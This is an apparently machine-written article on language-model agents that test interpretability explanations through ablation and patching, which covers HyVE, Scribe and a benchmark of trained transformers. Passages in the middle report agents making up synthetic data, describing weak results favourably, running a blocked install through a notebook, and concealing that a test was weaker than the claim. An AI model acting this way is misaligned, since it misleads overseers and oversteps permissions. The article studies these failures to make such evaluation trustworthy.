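# Language model agents that test interpretability explanations by intervention

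## Circuits, explanations and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. The explanations are usually short sentences in plain English, such as "this attention head averages a signal over earlier tokens". To test an explanation, researchers intervene on the network by disabling or replacing the part it describes while the network runs, then see what changes. They have recently begun to use agents for this testing. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools or running code and reading the results before the next step. It designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, and reports whether the explanation holds. The network under study is called the target model, to distinguish it from the language model that drives the agent.

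An explanation in English leaves open details that a program must specify, so someone has to decide what the explanation implies before anyone can test it. An agent that makes this decision may choose an interpretation that makes the test easier to pass. Researchers only began to measure how often this happens, and at which step, in 2026.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the target models are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

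Attention heads move information between positions. Inside each head, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head draws on, or "attends to", and the value and output matrices determine what it writes into the residual stream. MLP layers transform the contents of the residual stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still like to study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

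A component is any part of the target model that a researcher can single out and change, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature (a pattern of activity across many neurons). A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The difference between the two names' logits averaged 3.56, and most of the experiments used this logit difference as their metric.

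Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, and they describe the main classes as steps in a small algorithm. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to steer the attention of Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" among the names earlier in the sentence, and copy what they attend to into the output.

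That last sentence is a typical explanation of a component, and it contains two sub-claims that can be tested separately: the head attends to the right name, and it copies whatever it attends to. The researchers checked both. The average attention on "Mary" was 0.59 out of a possible 1. To test the copying, they passed the model's early representation of a name through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was in more than 95% of samples for each of the three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

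Neither check can replace the other. GPT-2 small also has heads that Wang and colleagues named Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names much as the Name Movers do but lower those names' scores. Testing only the attention half of the explanation would not have distinguished the two kinds of head.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

Ablation removes a component's contribution. A crude method is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on the usual level of that output, so zeroing it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information the component carries. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. If a head writes a name, the average preserves the information that there is a name, but not which one. The choice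 of reference sentences matters. The researchers used sentences with three unrelated names because one name always repeats in the original sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved that clue.

An ablation with little effect is hard to interpret. When the team knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do the job took it over. The team called these Backup Name Mover Heads and suspected, but did not establish, that they come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

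Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence but inserts one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Researchers usually score a patch by the fraction of the gap between the two runs that it closes. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 points in the Eiffel Tower run and trails by 4 in the Colosseum run. If the patch gives "Paris" a lead of 5, it has closed 9 points of the 10-point gap, for a score of 0.9.

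The swap also works in the other direction. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) have their agent insert activations from an altered prompt into the run on the original prompt. This tests whether disturbing the component spoils the right answer, while the Eiffel Tower version tests whether the component is enough to restore it. The two tests can give different results, for example because of backup heads.

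Many researchers use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. The term also has a stricter sense, in which the researcher writes the explanation as a small program, makes the same swap in the program and the network, and checks whether their outputs still agree. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer transformer that outputs the running fraction of tokens equal to "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The proposed explanation is that its first MLP layer detects whether a token is "x". To test this, a researcher can take that layer's activation on an "x" and insert it at the position of the "c". The same swap in the program flips one yes-or-no variable and changes the outputs to 1, 1, 2/3. If the network gives the same outputs, and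 the reverse swap also works, the explanation has passed a demanding test, because it had to predict the exact outputs and not just that they would change.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the rate of agreement over many swaps. To measure it, someone has to write the program. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers typically treat a full specification of this kind as a prerequisite for the causal work, and an explanation in a sentence or two is usually far from that complete.

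### What an intervention adds

The Duplicate Token Heads show why researchers test explanations by intervention. These heads attend from the second "John" to the first, but the attention pattern alone doesn't show what information they pass on. For example, it could be the name or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching, replacing the output of these heads and of a related class called Induction Heads with output from sentences in which the position information was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves did. When they instead patched in output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the reduction was less than 8% of that from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. So the information these heads pass on is almost entirely about position.

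While a model runs normally, a component's activity and the model's answer both depend on the input, so they can be correlated without one causing the other. If a researcher changes the component and keeps the input the same, any change in the answer must be caused by the change to the component.

This still falls short of the "definitive causal claims" that, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, patching can support. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that people often confuse four properties of a variable in a network, namely being present, being attributable to particular components, being open to perturbation, and actually being used. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a certain wrong answer, which raised the rate at which three models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then looked for signs that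 a model draws on this hint internally when it later explains its choice. In the most promising case, he found a direction in the model's activity that encoded the hint almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a clear effect. However, a second direction, fitted in the same way but with scrambled labels so that it could not encode the hint, reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

An intervention can therefore show that a component matters without showing what it matters for. Supporting a claim about the component's content requires a comparison in which only that content differs, as with the names and positions above.

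### Why agents do the explaining

Finding a circuit used to be slow manual work, but since 2023 programs have done much of it. Khan and colleagues cite ACDC, which prunes a model's computation step by step and uses interventions to decide which parts to keep, and later methods that estimate the importance of each connection with less compute. These methods produce a list of components without an account of what any of them does.

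People still have to explain what a circuit does. According to Haklay and colleagues, published circuit analyses have typically taken several researchers a lot of time. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits its method found in Claude took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and suggested that AI might help. Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues both built agents to do this work. The agents receive a finished circuit and explain it component by component.

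*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk on an agent that checks other agents' interpretability research, observed that models such as Claude and Gemini already did such research when told to, and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting them. Explanations also have more practical uses than before. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards nearer-term safety work, including investigations into why a model misbehaved. A wrong explanation that passed a weak test would do more damage in this work than in a study of GPT-2 small.

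### From a sentence to a test

Formalizing an explanation means translating it into a specified intervention, a set of inputs, a measurement and a predicted result. Each of these requires a decision that the explanation leaves open. For example, earlier researchers had labelled an attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Whether this refutes the label depends on what the label meant. The label is wrong if it meant that the previous token nearly always receives the most attention, but it may be right if it meant "more often than any other position" or "on the sentences in the original study".

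Some readings are weaker than any reasonable person would intend. Suppose an agent has to test whether a certain head is a Name Mover, and it decides to ablate the head and predict that the logit difference will fall. An S-Inhibition Head could pass this test as well, although its job is to steer attention and not to copy the answer. This is a weakened test, one that the explanation could pass even if one of its sub-claims were false. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats claims that a component causally supports a behaviour as a class of their own, separate from claims that the network implements some higher-level model. The ablation test in effect swaps a claim about what the head does for a claim that the head matters. (It isn't even reliably lenient. With backup heads standing by, a genuine Name Mover might fail it.)

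A test can fall short of a claim in three ways, and each calls for a different response. The first is an honest simplification, in which researchers test less than they claim but say so, and readers therefore know how far to trust the claim. For example, Wang and colleagues checked their Duplicate Token Heads on sequences of random tokens and called this a partial validation. They also listed the checks they had skipped for lack of time, such as whether the heads' output matrices copy information about position.

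A mistake is a gap that the tester has not noticed. One agent in the experiments by Khan and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer detects spam by aggregating features from previous tokens. It planned to patch the layer at the spam positions and ablate one neuron, and it expected performance to drop. The plan did not include a test of the aggregation. An MLP layer cannot aggregate features across tokens by itself, because it processes one position at a time. The missing test looks like an oversight, though the plan alone is not enough to be sure.

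In a concealed substitution, the agent notices that its test is weaker than the claim but reports the result as if it had tested the whole claim. It would be premature to rule this out. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the notable misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems, although he does not connect them with interpretability experiments.

A concealed substitution can produce the same explanation, code and verdict as a mistake. Most studies compare the test with the claim, which can show that the test was weaker but not that the agent meant it to be. Khan and colleagues' human raters, for example, judged only whether a planned experiment would meaningfully support or refute the hypothesis. The agent's written reasoning could sometimes show whether the substitution was deliberate, for instance if it noted that a sub-claim was hard to test and the final report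 left this out. The absence of such a note is weaker evidence, and probably getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

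## How the agents go from a hypothesis to running code

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), works in fixed stages and records its output at each one. A reader can therefore compare the hypothesis, the planned test, the code and the verdict to find the stage at which a claim was dropped.

### HyVE's stages

HyVE gets the finished circuit and a few examples of the target model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It carries its earlier conclusions forward as it moves from one component to the next. Khan and colleagues tell it at the outset that every component on the list is causally relevant, so an ablation that shows only that a component matters adds no new information.

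| Stage | What HyVE receives | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Task examples, list of components, access to the target model | A plan, then code, then a short description of what it saw |
| Hypothesis | The observation, any hypotheses it has already refuted | A hypothesis, with one to three sentences of reasoning |
| Validation plan | The hypothesis and the observation | Goal, procedure, inputs, expected result |
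| Code and decision | The hypothesis, the plan, access to the target model | Code, then "support" or "refute" with an explanation |
| Labelling | The final hypothesis for every component, five role tags | One tag and a one-sentence description per component |
| Summary | The labels, the hypotheses, the task examples | How information flows through the circuit, and what the task is |

During observation, HyVE may look at activations and attention patterns but may not intervene. Khan and colleagues then ask it for a precise, falsifiable hypothesis about what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it contributes downstream, so the hypothesis contains at least three sub-claims.

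The format for the validation plan allows less text. Besides a title, it has four fields of one to three sentences each: the goal (the specific prediction under test), the procedure, the inputs (the activations the code will need) and the expected result. An agent could fit several predictions into this format, but it isn't required to address each sub-claim, and human raters found many of the plans incomplete.

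The expected result is also one-sided. Khan and colleagues say the plan specifies what would support or refute the hypothesis, but in their published prompt they ask only for what should appear if the hypothesis is correct. An agent can fill in every field without considering whether a rival explanation predicts the same thing. Adding a field for the refuting result would take one more sentence.

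HyVE runs the test with three tools, which let it list files, read them, and execute Python. One file is a helper library with functions for ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions. The agent may call these, write its own code, or both, as long as the experiment includes at least one causal intervention. The target model is already loaded in memory, along with functions that turn task tokens into model inputs and logits back into task answers. Each execution runs in a fresh sandboxed process, so variables don't carry over between attempts. If the code fails, HyVE receives the error message and can revise the code. After five attempts in a stage, it has to conclude with whatever evidence it has, even if it has none.

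Khan and colleagues instruct HyVE to choose "refute" when the result is ambiguous, which is a sensible way to keep it from reading support into unclear evidence. The agent must name the claim that the evidence contradicts when it refutes a hypothesis, but when it supports one, it only has to summarize the results in two or three sentences and explain why they fit, and doesn't have to list which sub-claims the test covered.

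After a refutation, HyVE proposes a new hypothesis, up to a total of three per component. If the third also fails, HyVE keeps it as a tentative explanation and moves on. The labelling-stage prompt presents the final hypotheses under the heading "Validated hypotheses", with no separate section for tentative ones.

HyVE receives the role tags only at this point, because Khan and colleagues did not want the agent to fit its hypotheses to them. In the last stage, the agent infers the task from both the component explanations and the examples, with instructions to trust the examples where the two conflict. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that the component explanations are right.

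### A run on one MLP layer

Khan and colleagues published a full run on their example transformer, which outputs the running fraction of "x" tokens. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone and examined the first MLP layer.

HyVE first recorded the layer's output on the tokens "x", "c", "a" and "b" and measured the distances between the outputs. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. From this, HyVE hypothesized that the layer is a yes-or-no detector for "x" that writes the same signal into the residual stream at every position.

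To test the hypothesis, HyVE patched the layer's output in both directions. The normalized effect, which is usually 1 when the gap is fully closed, was about 0.97 when HyVE replaced "x" with "c" and about 0.99 in the reverse direction. HyVE concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis and later chose the tag "indicator", which matches the benchmark's answer. It also correctly described the task as reporting the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

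Khan and colleagues use this plan as their example of one that tests every claim in the hypothesis, which seems slightly generous. Suppose the layer wrote a different code for each of the four letters, instead of a yes-or-no signal. Swapping "x" and "c" could change the answer just as much, because the attention head in the next layer only has to distinguish "x" from everything else. The evidence against this alternative comes from the earlier comparison, in which "c", "a" and "b" produced nearly identical outputs. HyVE therefore needed the comparison to show what the signal distinguishes, as well as the intervention to show that the model uses it, although only the intervention belongs to the validation stage.

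The two published effect sizes do not distinguish between positions, so the claim about position needs a separate test. The agent could take the layer's output on an "x" early in the sequence and insert it at a later position.

### Where the known roles come from

Checking whether HyVE got this component right requires knowing the right answer. For circuits in ordinary language models, the best available answer is usually another researcher's explanation, which may be wrong. To avoid this problem, Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs.

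The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Operations that transform each token separately correspond to MLP layers, and operations that select some positions and average over them correspond to attention heads. The running-fraction program needs one of each. It marks every token as "x" or not, then averages the marks over all positions so far.

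*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that converts RASP programs directly into transformer weights. It represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an MLP or attention block. Then it assigns the blocks to layers and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. The compiled running-fraction model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, with twelve for the input, one for the mark for "x", and one for the fraction.

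Compiled models are easy to read but very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two features share a dimension. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to reproduce the compiled ones, pairing each working part of the compiled model with a component of the new one. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in both models and penalized the new model whenever its output differed from the compiled model's.

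Earlier researchers had trained models this way, but their method never disturbs the components that have no partner, so these can end up doing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three internal nodes, only one of them in the intended circuit. Even if the network gives perfect answers and the intended node passes every swap, the other two nodes can still affect the output. Their stricter method also swaps the activations of the unpaired components and penalizes any departure from the correct answer. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output 100% of the time on held-out data.

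Khan and colleagues used 84 of the 86 models in this collection. They left out two that perform the indirect-object task, since an agent's training data might already describe that circuit. For each component in the other circuits, they used the pairing to find the RASP variable it implements, then wrote a one-sentence note on its role and gave it one of five tags. They annotated 163 components in total, 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The circuits average fewer than two components each, and the largest has ten.

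| Tag | Type of component | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | Transforms the value at each position into another non-binary value | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | Merges two or more signals into one | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | Detects a property of a token and outputs yes or no | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count or fraction | 32 |
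| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The agent can often guess a component's tag without running any experiments, because it always knows whether the component is an MLP layer or a head. If it answered "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head, it would be right on 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. HyVE scored between 67% and 79%, depending on the backbone. The notes are a much better test of whether the agent has understood a component.

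The notes also have limits. Gupta and colleagues point out that their training keeps the unpaired components from interfering on inputs typical of the task, but not necessarily on others. An agent that invents unusual inputs may therefore see behaviour that the notes do not cover. The training also acts on the outputs of heads and MLP layers, not directly on attention patterns. For instance, the note for the attention head in the running-fraction model describes it as working "by attending over previous positions". That is true of the program, and the trained head must also get information from those positions, but the training does not determine how it spreads its attention among them.

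Still, this is a much more reliable answer key than published explanations of natural circuits, and it is cheap to use. Khan and colleagues estimate that running HyVE on all 84 circuits cost $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit.

### Fixed functions instead of free code

HyVE is free to write its own code, so it can fail in many ways. It can patch the wrong layer, mishandle the start-of-text marker, or write a metric that doesn't measure what the plan describes. Some of these errors crash the program, while others produce a plausible number.

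Haklay and colleagues avoided most of these problems by not letting their agent write code. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, chooses from four functions and fills in their arguments, and a separate program executes the calls. One function lists the tokens of a prompt with their positions. Another returns a head's attention pattern. A third applies the "logit lens", which converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities, as if no later layers existed. The fourth performs activation patching.

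The agent starts with 20 prompts from the task, plus attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of them. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes several competing hypotheses, and proposes experiments, stating the purpose of each. Haklay and colleagues require it to run patching experiments at some point and encourage it to write new prompts. It stops when it declares a final hypothesis. On average it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 function calls per component. Another call to Claude then groups the components by function, without further experiments.

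In this design, the agent formalizes a hypothesis almost entirely by choosing prompts, positions and tokens to track. A sample run shows that an agent can do this well. The agent was studying head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover in the indirect-object circuit. In the initial results, the head attended mostly to the recipient, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in the first three prompts. The agent listed five hypotheses, ranging from a head specialized in verbs of giving to a simple preference for names early in the sentence. It then wrote sentences with other verbs, with the names in a different order, and with three people. These are good experiments because the hypotheses predict different results.

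Its final explanation was weaker. The agent found that patching did not transfer specific names and concluded that the head encodes position or structure, not the identity of the name. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wang and colleagues that the Name Movers copy names. The agent seems to have followed a rule in the patching function's documentation that an activation carries identity if patching it raises the probability of the inserted entity's answer. But GPT-2 small has other Name Movers, which were still writing the original name, so patching one head may not change the answer much, whatever that head carries.

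Fixed functions also limit which claims the agent can test. The patching function returns the effect of each component separately, so the agent cannot knock out several heads at once, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads. The agent also cannot pass a name through a head's value and output matrices, as they did to check copying. If a sub-claim needs one of these experiments, the agent has to test something else or leave the sub-claim untested.

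The arguments can also be wrong. The researchers made this mistake themselves in the documentation, where an example call patches position 10 of "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is" and a comment labels that position "Italy". Position 10 is actually "city", or "capital" if the count includes the start-of-text marker. The function would return a well-formed result for the wrong word. Haklay and colleagues tell the agent that it is important to look up token positions first, but nothing forces it to.

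### A coding agent in a notebook

Scribe, from the interpretability company Goodfire, connects a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, to a Jupyter notebook, a document in which code runs in blocks and the results appear below each block. The agent can write any code, and Scribe automatically records all the code and output in the notebook so a reviewer can follow what happened.

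In October 2025, Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* described direct access to a notebook as the biggest lesson from several months of using agents for research. The main advantage is that the notebook keeps its state, so the agent can load a large model once and, when a later block fails, fix and rerun only that block. But an intervention that the agent installs in one block and forgets to remove can still be active several experiments later. HyVE rules this out by running each attempt in a fresh process, which means every attempt has to be self-contained.

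Scribe's openness makes it suitable for questions that no fixed set of functions would cover. Goodfire gave it a genomics model, a dictionary of learned features and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. One feature it found responds to ribosomal RNA, and human researchers had already reported that feature. But Scribe doesn't require the agent to state a hypothesis, write a plan or intervene on anything, and without such requirements an agent may not intervene. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same information as HyVE but not the workflow, it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 tasks.

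Goodfire also reported several ways in which agents made their results look better than they were. Some agents that could not fix a bug generated synthetic data instead. One explained that it could not download the dataset, so it would draw the trend "we'd expect to see". Others described poor results favorably, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) "meaningful signal". Others accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy that was caused by a bug. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, reported without frequencies, and Goodfire expected many of the problems to fade as models improved. The synthetic data is still the most worrying example for anyone relying on an agent's verdict, because the agent made up the trend after stating that it could not get the real data.

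Agents also got around restrictions. When permission settings blocked an agent from installing software through its normal command line, it noticed that it could run the same command through the notebook. The documentation for Goodfire's *Scribe* includes a warning about this route. The obvious safeguard for interpretability experiments is a sandbox, as in HyVE. To guard against misleading results, Goodfire used other models as critics, either after the experiment or while it was running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

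Seer, a library for running agents on target models, lets researchers choose between a notebook mode that gives the agent full access and a local mode that restricts it to functions they have exposed. For testing a specific explanation, an arrangement like HyVE's seems the best compromise, because the agent can write experiments that the helper functions do not cover but must state its plan first. Fixed functions make more sense when the researcher already knows which experiments would test the explanation.

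### Testing someone else's explanation

HyVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues both test hypotheses they wrote themselves, which is probably easier than checking an explanation that a person or another agent supplied.

An agent that writes its own hypothesis has just looked at the component. It can phrase the claim in terms its tools can measure, leave out anything it doesn't know how to test, and propose something else if the test fails. None of these options is legitimate when the explanation is supplied. The agent then has to work out what another author meant by "detects" or "moves information", and it can't drop a sub-claim that is awkward to test without changing the question. But a supplied explanation also gives the agent some independence, because when one model observes a component, writes the hypothesis and designs the test, a misunderstanding at the first step can carry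 through to the last.

There is less evidence about this second job. The closest comes from *The Story is Not the Science*, in which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Scribe ten replication tasks. Each task used a research goal and a hypothesis from an established paper, and the agent had to write a plan and run experiments that tested the hypothesis directly. They also built MechEvalAgent, which checks finished research, including repositories written by humans. It reads the plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal when an agent has replaced the intended method with one that gives more favourable results.

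Neither part of the study shows how well an agent would judge an explanation that might be false. The hypotheses in the replication tasks came from published work, so most of them are presumably true, and an agent that confirmed every one would usually be right. It might not even need the experiments, because, as Bai and colleagues note, an agent can fall back on conclusions it has memorized. MechEvalAgent does check claims that may be wrong, but it audits a whole project with access to the original experiments, rather than designing a test from a single sentence.

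A more direct test would give agents a mix of true and false explanations and count how often they reject the false ones. AgenticInterpBench already contains most of the material needed for this test. Its 163 notes describe components with known roles, and a researcher could change only one sub-claim in each note, such as which tokens a layer detects. HyVE's validation stage takes hypotheses as plain text, so it could take an altered note in place of one of HyVE's own hypotheses.

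## Turning a sentence into predictions that an intervention can refute

The other component of the running-fraction model is an attention head in the second layer. The first MLP layer writes a yes-or-no mark, the is-x signal, at every token. In one description, HyVE said in essence that the head reads this signal from earlier positions, attends preferentially to "x", and writes the running fraction of "x". Khan and colleagues rated the description partly correct. The head turns the marks into a running fraction, but the program behind the model gives every position the same weight, so they marked the clause about preferential attention as wrong.

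An ablation would not have exposed the error. In one plan for this head, the agent proposed to mean-ablate the head on sequences with different running fractions and measure how the output changed. Human raters scored this plan as a partial test. Its hypothesis was only that the head "attends to prior positions". The word "preferentially" may have been added to the description after the experiment, or it may come from another run.

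### What a formalization has to fix

To test the description, the tester has to specify seven things: the component, the variable it carries, inputs that differ in that variable, the intervention, the measurement, the predicted result, and a result that would refute the claim. The English sentence gives only the component and, loosely, the variable, so the tester has to supply the rest.

The variable also needs a precise definition. The model's task includes the current token in the count, so the correct answer at the last position of c, x, a, x is 2/4. An agent that took "earlier positions" literally would leave out the last "x", expect 1/3, and reject the explanation even though the head works.

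The inputs should differ in the variable and in as little else as possible, as in c, x, a, x and c, x, x, x. The choice of inputs also determines what the claim covers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) states claims about circuits precisely enough for an automated solver to either prove them or return a counterexample. This required declaring a finite set of prompts for each claim. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, passed on all 1,280 prompts in its set, but the solver found a counterexample outside the set.

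Somani counts the type of ablation and the measured output as parts of the claim too. The quotation circuit only has to score the right mark above the wrong one, so the proof doesn't show whether the model would output a quotation mark at all. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes a similar point about the choice of interventions. In one of its examples, the experimenter swaps each variable with a fixed probability. A high score at a probability of 0.1 means the explanation holds under mild disturbance. A high score at 0.5 supports a different claim that is harder to meet, although both scores would be called fidelity.

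The predicted result can be a direction ("the output falls") or a value, and a value is much easier to refute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses "counterfactual label" for the output that the proposed algorithm gives after the intervention. The network has to match this value.

The tester should also write down what result would refute the explanation before running anything, which HyVE's plan format does not require. This result needs a margin, because trained networks rarely match a predicted value exactly. If the prediction is a rate, such as how often the network and the explanation agree, the margin also determines the number of runs. The simplest bound in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* requires 738 randomly drawn interventions to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if the experimenter keeps checking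 the results and stops when they look good, which an agent working in a loop can easily do.

### The running-fraction head in numbers

Suppose the head's output is the average of the is-x marks, weighted by attention, where "x" has the mark 1 and every other token has the mark 0. At the last position of c, x, a, x, a head that attends equally to all four tokens writes 2/4 = 0.50. If it attends three times as strongly to each "x", the weights are 1, 3, 1 and 3, and it writes 6/8 = 0.75. (The description does not give the strength of the preference. Three is only an illustration, and a real test would have to set a minimum.)

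The running fraction is 0.50, but under this assumption a head with a strong preference for "x" writes 0.75. The description's two clauses are therefore compatible only if a later component converts 0.75 back into 0.50. An agent could have noticed this conflict without an experiment.

Mean ablation removes the model's information about how many tokens are "x", so its answers get worse whether the head's attention was equal or preferential. HyVE planned a slightly more refined test, measuring how the gap between the normal and ablated outputs changes with the running fraction of "x" tokens. But the ablated head's output is constant, so the variation in the gap comes from the normal runs, and the gap increases with that fraction under either kind of attention. The ablation shows only that the head matters, which was already known.

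Patching can distinguish the two versions. The tester takes the third token's is-x signal and its key, which the head uses to compute how much attention the token gets, from a run in which that token is "x", and inserts them into the run on c, x, a, x. With equal attention, the head then writes 3/4 = 0.75. With preferential attention, the weights are 1, 3, 3 and 3, so it writes 9/10 = 0.90.

| Intervention on c, x, a, x | Head's output with equal attention | Head's output with attention three times as strong on "x" |
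|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Patch the third token's signal and key to "x" | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Patch only the third token's key to "x" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean-ablate the head | A fixed average | A fixed average |

The patch works as a test only if the tester predicts the values, because "the output rises" is true in both columns. The normalized score that researchers usually report for patching would also hide the difference, since it is 0.25/0.25 = 1 with equal attention and 0.15/0.15 = 1 with preferential attention. To get values, the tester needs a scale for the vector that the head writes. One option is to define its output as 0 on a sequence with no "x" and 1 on a sequence of only "x", since the two versions agree on those sequences.

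Patching only the key is a better test of the attention clause. If attention is equal, the patch does not change the output. If the head attends more to "x", the new key shifts attention to a token whose mark is still 0, and the output falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

This test also works if a later component converts the head's output back into the true fraction, which would make the model's final answers right on every ordinary sequence. Patching the signal and the key together would not reveal the preference in those answers, because the head would behave as if the sequence were c, x, x, x. Patching the key alone creates a combination that no ordinary sequence produces. The conversion that turns 0.75 into 0.50 turns 0.60 into 0.33, so the model's answer would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas with equal attention it would stay at 1/2.

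For this clause, the tester could also look at the attention pattern, which would be 0.25 on every token in one case and 0.375 on each "x" in the other. Perhaps HyVE did look, and the trained head does favour "x" a little, which its training would have allowed.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Researchers have two exact standards for what a complete formalization contains. One is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a common theory for interpretability methods. The explanation becomes a small causal model H with its own variables, and the network is a larger causal model L. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of H's variables, and a map ω translates each intervention on H into an intervention on the network. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i under consideration,

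τ(L(x, ω(i))) = H(x, i)

where L(x, ω(i)) and H(x, i) are the states of the two models after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same values as intervening on the explanation.

The other standard comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which defines a hypothesis as a claim about which activations an experimenter can replace with activations from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. The experimenter then makes those replacements and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if the head uses only the is-x signal, replacing the signal at "a" with the signal at "c" should not change the behaviour.

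Neither standard would catch the false clause automatically. A causal model whose only variables are the is-x marks and the running fraction has no variable for attention, so it could pass every swap without testing "preferentially". Causal scrubbing has the same gap. Whether attention is equal or preferential, the head's output depends only on the sequence length and the number of "x" tokens, so both versions of the claim allow the experimenter to swap "a" for "c" or change the order. But replacing the key of "a" with the key of "x" leaves the output unchanged only if attention is equal. Either standard can test the clause only if the tester represents the keys separately in the formal hypothesis.

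A hypothesis can also pass by claiming very little. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that permits no replacements always passes because the test changes nothing. In causal abstraction, a hypothesis can pass because researchers usually measure less than the definition requires. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so a hypothesis can score perfectly even if its intermediate variables don't match the model's.

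Méloux and colleagues also tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then deliberately broke each explanation or system. Only causal measures that included interventions on the parts an explanation leaves out reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones. Their own measure includes these interventions, passed every test, and can stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. For the running-fraction head, the equivalent would be to disturb the other heads and check that the answer stays the same.

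### A rival for every sub-claim

The example suggests a general check that does not need a full causal model. For each sub-claim, the tester names a rival explanation that denies the sub-claim but keeps as much of the original explanation as possible, then asks whether the planned experiment would give a different result if the rival were true. If it would not, the experiment does not test that sub-claim.

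The description of the head contains at least four sub-claims. The numbers below assume equal attention except in the row about attention.

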